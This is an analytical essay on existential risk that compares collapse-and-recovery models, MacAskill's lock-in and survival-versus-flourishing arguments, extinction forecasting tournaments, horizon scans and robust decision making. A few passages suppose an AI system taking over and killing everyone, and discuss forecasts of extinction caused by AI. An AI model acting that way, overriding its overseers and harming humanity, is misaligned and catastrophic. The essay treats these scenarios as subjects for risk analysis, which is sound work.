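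Lost skills are one such danger. In the 1840s, more than 100 well-equipped men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for many generations, because they didn't know how to hunt there. City dwellers might be almost as helpless on farmland, but Rodriguez notes that between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming. She expects that if half of humanity died, at least tens of millions of these farmers would still have the land, tools and knowledge to feed themselves.

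Humanity could avoid extinction for a generation without recovering, and Rodriguez left the return of industry and the risk of a second catastrophe for separate work. Ord was optimistic about recovery in *The Precipice*. He noted that isolated peoples had independently founded civilisations at least seven times, and that survivors today would inherit domesticated crops, livestock and ruined cities full of metal, which is easier to reforge than to smelt from ore.

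History gives good evidence that survivors would return to farming and cities, but weaker evidence that they would return to industry. Agriculture began independently in several places, while the Industrial Revolution happened only once, in a country with plenty of easily mined coal. Such fuel is now much scarcer, and Bostrom worried that this would make rebuilding harder. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill expected civilisation to recover from most catastrophes but counted this problem as a reason to leave some coal in the ground. Survivors could also industrialise using charcoal, water power and salvaged machines, though perhaps more slowly. Even a delay of several thousand years would be short compared with the million years that a typical mammal species lasts.

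MacAskill also pointed to Hiroshima, which regained its pre-war population within about fifteen years of the atomic bomb. But the rest of Japan was there to help, and a global collapse would leave no region able to do the same. An ordinary drought or epidemic could then strike before survivors had rebuilt their stocks. Latent risks, such as the tendency of small groups to dwindle without industry, would appear only at this stage.

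### Collapse and recovery as a Markov model

A Markov model can turn these arguments into a probability of long-term survival. The analyst lists the states a society can be in and gives the probability of moving from each state to every other in one period. In the simplest version, these probabilities depend only on the present state. The figures below are invented, and each period is a century.

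| State now | Industrial next century | Collapsed | Recovering | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 89% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Collapsed | 0% | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Recovering | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Extinct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Let a be the chance that a collapsed society eventually becomes industrial again, and b the same chance for a recovering one. Reading along the rows gives

a = 0.50a + 0.45b

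b = 0.40 + 0.10a + 0.50b

These simplify to a = 0.9b and b = 0.8 + 0.2a, so a is about 0.88. A collapse therefore has an 88% chance of leading back to industry and a 12% chance of ending in extinction. On average, it takes less than 500 years to reach one of these outcomes.

For someone who cares only about the far future, the 12% chance that a collapse eventually ends in extinction matters far more than the delay. An industrial society has a 10% chance of collapsing in any century, so collapse adds about 1.2 percentage points per century to its risk of eventual extinction, slightly more than the 1% chance of dying out directly. Such a society gets about 45 industrial centuries on average, compared with 100 if it never collapsed and 9 if it never recovered from a collapse.

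The result is sensitive to the least certain figure in the table, the 5% risk of extinction in each collapsed century. If that risk were 0.5%, with the difference added to the chance of staying collapsed, a collapse would lead to extinction only about 1.4% of the time. Collapse would then add only 0.14 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so an analyst who counted only direct extinction would miss little.

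In the simple model, a society is also as likely to recover from its fifth collapse as from its first. This is unrealistic if each industrial age uses up more of the easily reached fuel. The analyst can allow for this by treating a first collapse and a second collapse as different states. If the chance of returning to industry halved with every collapse, from 88% to 44% and so on, each collapse would do permanent damage even when people recovered from it, and the average number of industrial centuries would fall from 45 to about 20.

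### A simulation of ten futures

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated collapse and recovery year by year for 1,000 years. They were partly interested in whether distant civilisations would be detectable, so their main measure was the "duty cycle", the share of time a civilisation is technologically active.

In each active year, technology improves by a fixed amount and resources shrink by a fixed amount. The society collapses when the resources run out or a random hazard strikes. It then loses some technology and stays dormant for a set number of years. Afterwards it regains a fixed fraction of its original resources and starts growing again. Blanco and colleagues ran this model 200 times for each of ten scenarios that futures researchers had written, varying most of the starting values slightly between runs.

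Seven of the ten civilisations collapsed in every run. The duty cycle was 38% in "Living with the Land", a society that lives within tight ecological limits, and 91% in "Deus Ex Machina", which features aggressive technological expansion. The "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden" societies never collapsed. When the researchers varied the inputs more widely, the speed of resource use and the fraction of resources restored after a collapse had the largest effects in most scenarios. They concluded that using resources more slowly may be at least as important for avoiding collapse as reducing existential hazards.

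Much of this can be worked out by hand from the inputs. "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden" use no resources and face no hazards, so they can't collapse. "Living with the Land" starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is then dormant for 100 years, gets back 60 units, uses them up in 24 years and collapses again. Over 1,000 years, this pattern gives a duty cycle of 38%.

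The 1,000-year figure only partly shows the lasting effect of the first collapse. After it, the society never has more than a tenth of its original resources, so it is active for only 24 years in every 124, or 19% of the time. Later collapses do no further permanent damage because the society always returns to the same fraction of its original resources.

Blanco and colleagues say that the values linking types of government to collapse and recovery are assumptions rather than observations. They also acknowledge that the model has no feedback from technology to resources, so a society that invents better solar panels or starts mining asteroids runs out of resources just as quickly as one that doesn't. This is why the amount of technology that survives a collapse had almost no effect on their results.

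The simulation cannot show whether survivors would recover, because no society in it can go extinct and every collapse ends in recovery, even one caused by an "existential" hazard. Its finding about resources therefore concerns how much of the time a civilisation is active, and provides little evidence about whether it would survive. Adding a small chance of extinction in each dormant year would make the model much more useful for studying survival, and the length of the dormant period would probably matter more.

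### Can extinction wash out too?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill challenges the idea that extinction is uniquely lasting. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space at around 50%. The chance that this part of space would stay empty is then at most about a quarter. If a replacement civilisation would be as good as a human one, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it seems.

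These probabilities are guesses. Tarsney cites research in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude, so nobody can have much confidence in a figure of 50%. Human-level intelligence has also evolved only once on Earth. But assuming that extinction would leave the universe empty for ever is an equally bold guess.

MacAskill's argument about AI takeover does not depend on such guesses. An AI system that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks such a takeover would be a disaster for the far future must believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. They therefore accept that an event this century can affect how good the distant future is, not only whether anyone exists in it. It would then be hard for them to insist that nobody can say anything about the long-term effects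 of, for example, a global dictatorship.

### How a society might lock in its values

An effect is lasting in MacAskill's sense if it could easily not have happened, it will probably persist for a large part of civilisation's lifetime, and people can tell in advance whether it makes the future better or worse. A "lock-in" is a strong case, in which an event greatly narrows the range of ways the long-term future might turn out. Society may keep changing afterwards, but only within that range.

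Few past rulers have come close to making their control permanent. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them by 1229, and the sect had disappeared by 1350. But destroying the Cathars did not prevent later rivals, and the Catholic Church lost its religious monopoly in western Europe less than three centuries after the crusade ended.

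MacAskill thinks new technology could remove the main reasons such attempts have failed. Rulers die, and their successors want different things. A ruler with advanced AI might avoid this by training a system to understand and enforce a constitution, then giving it control of the police and the army. Copies stored in many places would protect it from destruction. As the working copies learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they were still following the constitution.

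People might also live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies of their minds. They could design the preferences of the next generation, most of which might be AI systems, so that nobody ever wanted to rebel. Some might alter their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable.

Other developments would reduce outside disruption. A single world power would have no foreign enemies. Once people had discovered nearly every possible technology, no new invention could upset the existing order. And if defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, whichever groups settled space first might keep their territory forever.

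MacAskill expects some of this soon because he thinks artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work) will speed up technological progress enormously. In August 2025 he cited a forecast on the site Metaculus of a 77% chance of such AI by 2045. Rapid progress could give one country a decisive lead, and its leaders would have strong reasons to secure their position as dangerous new technologies appeared. He estimates that events this century will reduce the uncertainty about the future's value, measured as its variance, by about a third, with more than half of that reduction coming from events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

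Rulers could stay in power indefinitely without having a permanent plan from the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government uses ten years of secure power to obtain the next twenty, then uses those to obtain the next forty. If the periods keep doubling and the government has a 90% chance of getting through each one, it has a 35% chance of still being in power after ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. A government with a 10% risk of losing power every decade would have practically no chance of lasting that long.

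But even the first government would almost certainly fall in the end, because it would face a 10% risk in every period. To have a real chance of lasting forever, it must also make each period safer than the one before. If the risk halved each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of never falling would be about 81%. So a permanent lock-in requires rulers to improve their control faster than new threats appear.

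### Objections to lock-in

Tarsney's reason for expecting the effects of reforms to fade applies most clearly to a world in which people die, compete and change their minds. If MacAskill's technologies arrive, the past pace of institutional change is a poor guide to the future pace. But the technologies have to work almost perfectly. An AI system that enforced a constitution for a million years would have to apply it to situations its drafters never imagined, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system will keep its original goal through even a few years of learning.

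A systems researcher might add that removing every source of disruption can make a society more fragile. If copies of one AI system run the courts, the police and the army, the society has little of the variety that helps systems recover from shocks, and a hidden flaw would affect every copy at once. The regime might last for centuries and then fail completely. Its rulers could use several different AI systems to check one another, but those systems might interpret the constitution differently.

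Predicting whether the effect will be good or bad is also difficult. Someone who helps a democracy win a race for advanced AI might help preserve liberal values for a very long time. But if an authoritarian party later won an election there, the same work would have given it the most powerful tools of control ever built. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have shaped the far future, since some of their values have lasted for 250 years and could guide powerful AI systems. They could not have foreseen this influence through AI, though they might have predicted that a written constitution would outlast them.

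But lock-in can matter even if it is unlikely. Suppose a reform normally makes a difference for 100 years, but has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming locked in and making a difference for a million years. Its average duration is about 10,000 years, almost all of which comes from the unlikely case. The same reasoning made the value of reducing extinction risk so large under uncertainty about r. Anyone who accepts it for extinction needs a good reason to reject it for institutions, such as evidence that the chance of lock-in is far smaller or that nobody can tell good lock-ins from bad ones.

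### Surviving and flourishing

If some social changes can last as long as extinction, analysts need a way to compare them. With Philip Trammell, who also worked on the growth model of existential risk, MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, proposes

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability of getting through this century without losing nearly all of the future's value. F, for Flourishing, is how good the future will be on average if humanity gets through, as a fraction of the best future people could realistically achieve. The formula leaves out risk in later centuries, on the assumption that today's actions don't affect it.

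As an illustration, MacAskill and Trammell set S at 80% and F at 10%. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the best realistic one. Raising S by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point gives 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008, eight times as large.

They prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in each problem. Humanity is 20 points short of certain survival, so removing 1% of that shortfall raises S by 0.2 points and the value of the future by 0.0002. It is 90 points short of the best future, so removing 1% of that shortfall raises F by 0.9 points and the value by 0.0072, 36 times as much. Certain survival would raise the value of the future from 0.08 to 0.1, while a perfect future for those who survive would raise it to 0.8.

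Both comparisons favour flourishing whenever F is lower than S. If S were 20% and F were 60%, solving the survival problem would be worth six times as much as solving the flourishing problem. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* accepts that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

The value of F depends on ethics as well as predictions. MacAskill thinks that even a future most people would call a utopia could miss nearly all of the possible value, for instance because of an unnoticed moral mistake. Someone who thinks a free, peaceful and prosperous world would be close to the best possible might put F at 90%. With S still at 80%, survival would then be the larger problem by a factor of just over two.

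A large problem may also be intractable. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. They conclude only that the two deserve broadly similar priority. The washing-out argument also applies. With their illustrative figures, a one-point gain in F is worth more than a one-point gain in S only if the F gain is at least one-eighth as likely to last.

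S and F may also depend on each other. In another of their examples, the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was the badly run one, because most catastrophes happen there. On average, the future they saved is therefore worth 1.9% of the best one, about a fifth of the 10% average across both worlds.

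The same figures suggest a much larger benefit from improving how the world is run. Turning the badly run world into the well-run one would multiply the value of its future by 30. Better odds of survival would contribute a factor of about 1.6, and greater flourishing a factor of 19.

MacAskill and Trammell's work doesn't fit neatly into either approach. They multiply probabilities and values as a survival-focused analyst would, and they take path dependence as seriously as any systems researcher does. But while systems researchers study what makes a world well or badly run, MacAskill and Trammell simply assign numbers to the two cases, and their work includes no model of how a society gets from one state to the other.

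## Forecasting probabilities or exploring scenarios

Using MacAskill and Trammell's formula requires actual values for S and F, and the two approaches differ on whether such values are available.

Survival-focused analysts rely on forecasting, which assigns probabilities to outcomes, because they need those probabilities to calculate expected value. Many systems researchers prefer foresight, which explores plausible futures without necessarily assigning probabilities to them. They argue that the chance of a famine in 2080 depends on choices nobody has made yet, and that forecasters can assign probabilities only to outcomes they have thought of.

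Nuclear weapons illustrate both the appeal of foresight and its main problem. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914, while Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, still dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. But Wells had also written about an invasion from Mars, and readers could not tell from his books which of the two threats to prepare for.

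### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest attempt to forecast existential risk. Some of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate at predicting world events in earlier contests, mostly a year or less ahead. The others were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general.

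Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with a team from their own group, then joined a mixed team, and finally read another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate predictions and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, participants could earn rewards on the long-term questions by predicting other participants' answers.

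| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The groups disagreed about both how likely a catastrophe was and how often one would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's median extinction estimate by its median catastrophe estimate gives a very rough chance of extinction, given a catastrophe, of one in nine for the superforecasters and three in ten for the experts. Ord's 1 in 6 covers more than extinction, so it is not directly comparable with either group's extinction estimate.

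Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Perfectly rational people who shared all their evidence would have moved closer to agreement. Karger and colleagues suspect that people try harder to find support for their own opinions when nobody will be able to check the answer soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The superforecasters may also have been biased towards expecting little change, an assumption that works well over one year but may work badly over eighty.

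The institute later brought together a smaller group of people, some worried about AI and others sceptical of the danger. After eight weeks, the median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. The two sides largely agreed about what would happen by 2030, so waiting a few years might not settle their dispute.

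Humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to settle whether the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction risk or the experts' 6% was more accurate. Those estimates imply survival chances of 99% and 94%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.05. Forecasters normally demonstrate their accuracy on many similar questions, but they cannot do so for human extinction because there is only one human species.

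### How the short-term forecasts did

The tournament also included questions that would be resolved sooner, and by mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably better than a typical individual's, though there was no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

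Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups also expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had predicted $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50.

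The four AI questions all depend heavily on how fast AI was improving in general, so they count for little more than one question. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. The questions are also about AI's abilities, and people can agree that AI will become very capable while disagreeing about whether it will kill everyone. Still, an estimate of extinction risk that relied on slow progress in AI needs revising, and most of the progress came after the tournament.

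The institute found no consistent relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. This is weak evidence that none exists, because 38 questions, many about slow trends or unlikely events, are a poor way to rank skilled forecasters. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

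There is a little evidence about forecasts over decades. In 2023, Philip Tetlock, who also helped to run the tournament, and several colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but had no advantage on changes to national borders. Some subjects are therefore more predictable than others over a generation. Forecasters could learn from history how often nuclear weapons spread and borders change, but they have no such record for human extinction.

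### Ten ways to produce a number

In 2020, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods that researchers had used to estimate the probability of existential hazards, including personal guesses, surveys, extrapolation, fault trees and large scientific models. A fault tree breaks a disaster into the failures that would have to happen first. An accidental nuclear war, for example, might require a false alarm, officers who believe it, and a leader who orders an attack.

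Beard and his co-authors compared the methods by rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness to policymakers. They found no single best method, but were more concerned that researchers kept repeating figures from poor applications of each method when better applications existed. Repeating a guess in a few papers may lead readers to mistake it for a measurement.

In a published reply, Seth Baum agreed with much of the review but noted that, among the ten methods it covered, the easier ones generally gave worse results. A guess takes a minute to write down, while a good fault tree may take a team months. Baum also argued that decisions only sometimes require a probability, so analysts should start with the decision and work out what they need to know. If better ventilation in hospitals pays for itself by preventing ordinary flu, analysts don't need to estimate the chance of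 an engineered pandemic to justify it.

The wording of a question can affect a probability estimate more than the expertise of the person answering. In a survey connected with the tournament, members of the public typically put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at several per cent. When the organisers asked for odds as "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events for comparison, the median answer was below one in a million. Trained forecasters are probably more consistent, but their answers also depend on mental habits that nobody has tested on probabilities this small.

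### How a horizon scan works

Systems researchers often want to find neglected dangers before anyone tries to rank them by probability. One method is to read widely. According to *A list of lists of large catastrophes*, Tähtinen and colleagues (2024) examined 1,714 documents and interviewed 54 experts to list essentially every threat that societies might face. A horizon scan is more selective. William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at Cambridge, has run scans every year since 2009, usually in these steps:

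1. Each participant asks colleagues for ideas and submits a few issues with short descriptions.
2. Everyone scores the whole list privately, looking for issues that are both important and little known.
3. The organisers keep the highest-scoring issues, perhaps 30 or 40 of them.
4. Participants who did not propose an issue check the evidence for it and look for reasons to reject it.
5. The group discusses each remaining issue, then everyone scores it again in private.
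6. The organisers publish the top issues, usually fifteen.

The private scoring limits the influence of confident or senior people, while the discussion lets a specialist correct a mistake everyone else has made. An unlikely issue can score highly because it would be disastrous or because hardly anyone is working on it, so the scores are not probabilities.

In November 2026, the journal *One Earth* published a horizon scan of global catastrophic risks led by Sutherland and Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute, with 30 authors on four continents. Cremades (2026), one of those authors, summarised it in an online thread. The scan looked for emerging or neglected contributors to events that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt systems such as food, energy or government. That death toll is higher than the usual 10%, but the second condition lets in disasters that kill far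 fewer people. The experts ranked these fifteen issues highest:

1. The use of AI in nuclear weapons systems
2. States that lack the capacity to govern well
3. Famine caused by failures that spread through the global food system
4. Migration forced by climate change during a worsening polycrisis
5. Uncertainty about how much carbon the ocean will go on absorbing
6. Societies' declining ability to tell what is true
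7. Much more powerful state surveillance
8. Bioengineering arms races that involve AI
9. The loss of shared truth because of AI
10. Collisions and instability among objects in orbit
11. The failure of trade networks after the loss of major hubs
12. Political extremism resulting from ecological damage
13. Dangerous heat over large areas
14. Autonomous weapons with too little oversight
15. Termination shock after solar geoengineering

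State capacity is a government's ability to carry out tasks such as collecting taxes, enforcing laws and running public services. A state without it might fail to notice an epidemic, distribute food or keep a laboratory safe. Cremades argues that nearly all fifteen issues depend on whether institutions can respond and whether people regard them as legitimate, so weak institutions make every other risk worse. In the defence-in-depth model, low state capacity would weaken all three layers: prevention, response and resilience.

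Government capacity's second place shows that these experts think it important, but not how much risk better government would remove. More capacity is also not always safer, because a surveillance state, the issue in seventh place, has a great deal of it. Some of the other issues overlap, especially the two about truth, so the ranking depends partly on how the organisers divided the subject.

### Seventeen threats to health

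A month earlier, a very different group of experts reported on what might damage people's health between 2025 and 2100. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, chaired by Natalia Kanem and Christopher Murray, spent three years on the assessment and measured the damage in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. COVID-19 caused about 500 million DALYs.

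The commission identified 17 threats and judged that two have "extinction potential": the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). It left out asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions because they are so unlikely this century. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

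Each of the other 15 threats accounts for more than a billion avoidable DALYs. To calculate these, the commission modelled the best and worst plausible futures for each threat and took the difference. Obesity came first with 23.1 billion, followed by low education and income inequality. The list also includes climate change, natural pandemics, conventional war and the collapse of international health aid. Because the commission calculated each total separately, adding them would count some of the same lost years twice. The commission stressed the connections between threats, but its figures for individual threats don't measure how much harm those connections cause.

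The commission had no past cases from which to model the extinction threats. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that it used the 2022 tournament's estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI, which were 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists. These estimates were four years old and covered AI in general, not just malicious use. Anderson also reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

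The gap between 0.4% and 3% matters even by the commission's own measure. If 8 billion people each lost 40 years of healthy life to extinction, the total would be 320 billion DALYs. A 0.4% chance of extinction is then equivalent to about 1.3 billion DALYs, barely above the commission's threshold, while a 3% chance is equivalent to 9.6 billion, about two-fifths of the figure for obesity. The comparison is rough because the obesity figure is a difference between two futures, not an expected loss. It also leaves out future generations. With Parfit's 100 trillion future lives included, even a 0.4% chance would mean an expected loss of 400 billion lives, and the other 15 threats would look tiny unless they too affected humanity's survival.

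The commission and the horizon scan both count AI and nuclear weapons among the gravest dangers, but the commission lists them as two threats, while the scan's top issue is the combination of the two. The scan ranks weak government second. The commission lists no threat of that kind, though it does recommend that governments build health systems that are ready for major threats. These differences come largely from the questions each group asked. The commission looked for large losses of health that policy could prevent, while the scan was meant to identify neglected contributors to a global catastrophe. Obesity easily meets the commission's criterion but not the scan's, because it is neither neglected nor a contributor to a global catastrophe.

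Large opinion surveys are less useful for estimating long-term risk. For its 2026 *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries, and 36% expected a large-scale war within a year. This figure is the share of respondents who expected a war, not the probability of one. Respondents rated inaction on climate change as the most important of 28 risks, while biological risks and new pandemics fell furthest in importance. Nothing suggests that viruses have become that much less dangerous since COVID-19, so the fall probably reflects fading memories and more alarming news about other things.

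The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* surveyed more than 1,300 experts but looked only as far ahead as 2036. Of those experts, 18% chose economic confrontation between states as the top risk for 2026, and 14% chose armed conflict between states. Such surveys measure how concerned people are about a risk rather than how dangerous it is, but they can help in finding neglected risks by showing what leaders are likely to pay attention to.

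### Growing storylines with ParEvo

Rick Davies, a specialist in evaluating aid programmes, developed ParEvo (short for "participatory evolution"), an online method in which a group writes branching stories about the future. Participants can use these stories to explore how one disaster might lead to another, which a list of fifteen issues doesn't explain.

A facilitator starts with one paragraph, such as a report that a new disease has destroyed a third of the world's rice. Each of ten participants then anonymously writes a paragraph about what happens next. In the second round, everyone reads all ten continuations and adds to one of them. Storylines that nobody continues end there, while popular ones split into several branches. After perhaps eight rounds, participants judge which of the remaining stories are most likely and which are most desirable. The facilitator also studies who built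 on whose ideas and which possibilities the group abandoned.

ParEvo can produce chains of events that no single expert would have written. A plant scientist might introduce a crop disease, an economist might add export bans, and a soldier might add a border war. The abandoned branches can be just as informative. If nobody continues a story in which governments share food, the organisers can ask whether participants had good reasons to think it implausible or found it dull.

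However, a story's survival in this process is poor evidence that it is plausible. If ten participants chose what to continue at random, three or four of the first ten paragraphs would be dropped immediately, and after eight rounds all the remaining stories would typically descend from only two or three of them. Chance as well as judgement can therefore produce a narrow set of final stories. Organisers could check this by running the exercise with several separate groups and seeing whether they arrive at similar stories.

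### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, people don't know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are or how to value them. Robust decision making is a method for such cases that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 2003. Analysts start with a proposed action and simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, rather than first agreeing on a forecast and then choosing the best action for it. They look for the conditions in which the proposed action fails, change it to cope with them, and test it again.

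RAND researchers used this method with a water agency in southern California. They found that its long-term plan would do badly if the region became much drier, climate change cut imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at once. The agency could see where its plan was weak without needing a probability for every possible climate. It could then watch for those conditions and prepare extra measures.

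In this invented example, a government can spend the same budget in one of four ways. The table shows how many million lives each option would save in three scenarios. An option's "regret" in a scenario is how many more lives the best option for that scenario would have saved.

| Action | No food crisis | One failed world harvest | Ten years of weak sunlight | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
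| Ordinary health care | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Grain stocks | 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Factories that make food without sunlight | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Half stocks, half factories | 0 | 45 | 75 | 25 |

The mixed plan is not the best choice in any scenario, but it is at most 25 million lives worse than the best one. Someone who wants to avoid a terrible mistake might choose it without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. Minimising the largest regret is only one rule for comparing actions, and analysts who use robust decision making often prefer to show the trade-offs and leave the choice to others.

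### Can scenarios set priorities?

Survival-focused analysts object that scenarios without probabilities are not enough to decide how to spend a limited budget. If the failed harvest in the table has a 10% chance and the weak sunlight a 1% chance, health care saves 10 million lives on average, while the mixed plan saves about 5 million. A government that refused to use probabilities and chose the mixed plan would give up half the average benefit to guard against scenarios that will probably never happen.

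The choice of scenarios can also influence the result as much as a set of probabilities, but less openly, so whoever chooses the scenarios can decide which plan the rule favours. If the table gains an epidemic in which health care would save 200 million lives and the other plans none, the mixed plan's largest regret rises to 200 million while health care's stays at 90 million. The rule now favours health care, although nobody has said that an epidemic is likely.

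Defenders of robust decision making reply that analysts can bring in probabilities at the end, when they know which ones matter. If the weak sunlight has a 1% chance, the mixed plan beats health care only if the chance of a failed harvest is above about 21%. Two experts who put that chance at 2% and 15% should make the same choice, because both estimates are below the threshold. If their estimates were 15% and 40%, they would choose differently, and the government would know to investigate the chance of a failed harvest next. This fits Baum's advice to start from the decision.

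Systems researchers also say that precise-looking numbers give false confidence, and the tournament's results support this. Estimates of extinction risk still differed sixfold after four months of argument, which makes them a poor basis for small budget adjustments. But a government makes judgements about probability even when it leaves the numbers out. If it funds grain stocks but not defences against an alien invasion, it has treated a food shortage as more likely.

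In 2020, Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining the two methods. Researchers first write several scenarios, then choose early events that would suggest the world is moving towards one of them, and ask forecasters for the probability of each event. For a scenario in which food trade collapses, forecasters might estimate the chance that three large exporters will ban grain sales within two years. These estimates can be scored, and they help to show whether the scenario deserves more attention. They don't give the probability of the scenario's final disaster, since even three export bans might lead only to a year of high prices.

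The objection holds against dividing a budget using scenarios alone. Scenarios are still needed, though, because analysts had to think of the weak sunlight and the mixed plan before they could estimate the probability of one or compare the other with its alternatives. A rough range of probabilities is enough for most decisions, provided the analyst checks whether the best choice changes within that range.

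### How could a scenario exercise fail?

A forecaster who gives many events a 90% chance has clearly failed if only half of them happen. Scenario writers can say that they never predicted anything, which makes their work hard to criticise but hard to trust. Still, it would be unfair to judge a scenario by whether it literally comes true, because if each of eight steps has an even chance of happening as described, the whole story has a 1 in 256 chance, even if every step is sensible.

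People usually defend forecasts and scans by listing what they got right. Cremades points out that the *One Earth* researchers did their scan in 2024 and that several of its issues have since been in the news, including extreme heat, surveillance, autonomous weapons and threats to food trade. But all of these were also in the news before 2024. As with Turchin's forecast of unrest, nobody had set a threshold for success beforehand.

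Ten years after their first conservation scan, Sutherland and colleagues made a more careful check of its results. Of its fifteen issues, five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution and laboratory-grown meat. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. This is a respectable record, but they were judging their own work, and nobody knows how many other issues would have done equally well.

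Participants in a horizon scan reject most of the issues they start with, and these rejected issues can serve as a comparison group. The organisers could publish them alongside the chosen ones, state what would count as becoming important, and have outsiders judge all the issues ten years later without knowing which ones the experts had chosen. Suppose eight of the fifteen chosen issues became important. The experts would have shown real skill if only six of 60 rejected issues did too, but their scoring would have added nothing if 32 did, because that is the same rate as among the chosen issues.

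An exercise meant to improve thinking needs a different test. In experiments that Tetlock described in 2005, experts worked through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. The scenarios made many outcomes seem more likely at once, so some experts gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%, and their forecasts became less accurate. This is good reason to doubt that vivid scenarios will correct a narrow view of risk, though it doesn't show that they are useless for inventing plans.

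Researchers could test that use by randomly assigning some groups of officials to a ParEvo exercise and giving others the same time to read ordinary briefings. All the groups would then write plans for a food crisis, and a separate team would test the plans in simulated crises that no group had seen. The exercise would have failed if its plans performed no better than the others. Robust decision making allows a more direct test, because its analysts state the conditions in which a plan should fail. If the California agency's plan broke down in a wet decade with plentiful imports, the analysis would have missed an important weakness.

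## What each approach implies for choosing interventions

Governments and charities have to choose between different ways of preventing catastrophes, such as stricter rules for pathogen laboratories and larger stores of grain. Survival-focused analysts usually start with the largest threat and look for ways to reduce it, while systems researchers usually start with a weakness that would make many threats more damaging.

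### Ranking the threats

Effective altruists sometimes write their comparison of problems as a product of importance, tractability and neglect, in that order:

benefit of an extra dollar = benefit of solving 1% of the problem × percentage solved per 1% increase in funding × percentage increase in funding per dollar

An extra $1 million increases a $10 million field by 10%, but a $1 billion field by only 0.1%. If the two problems are equally tractable, the neglected one is the better choice unless the other is more than a hundred times as important. This calculation works less well for projects that achieve nothing until they are complete, such as a space telescope.

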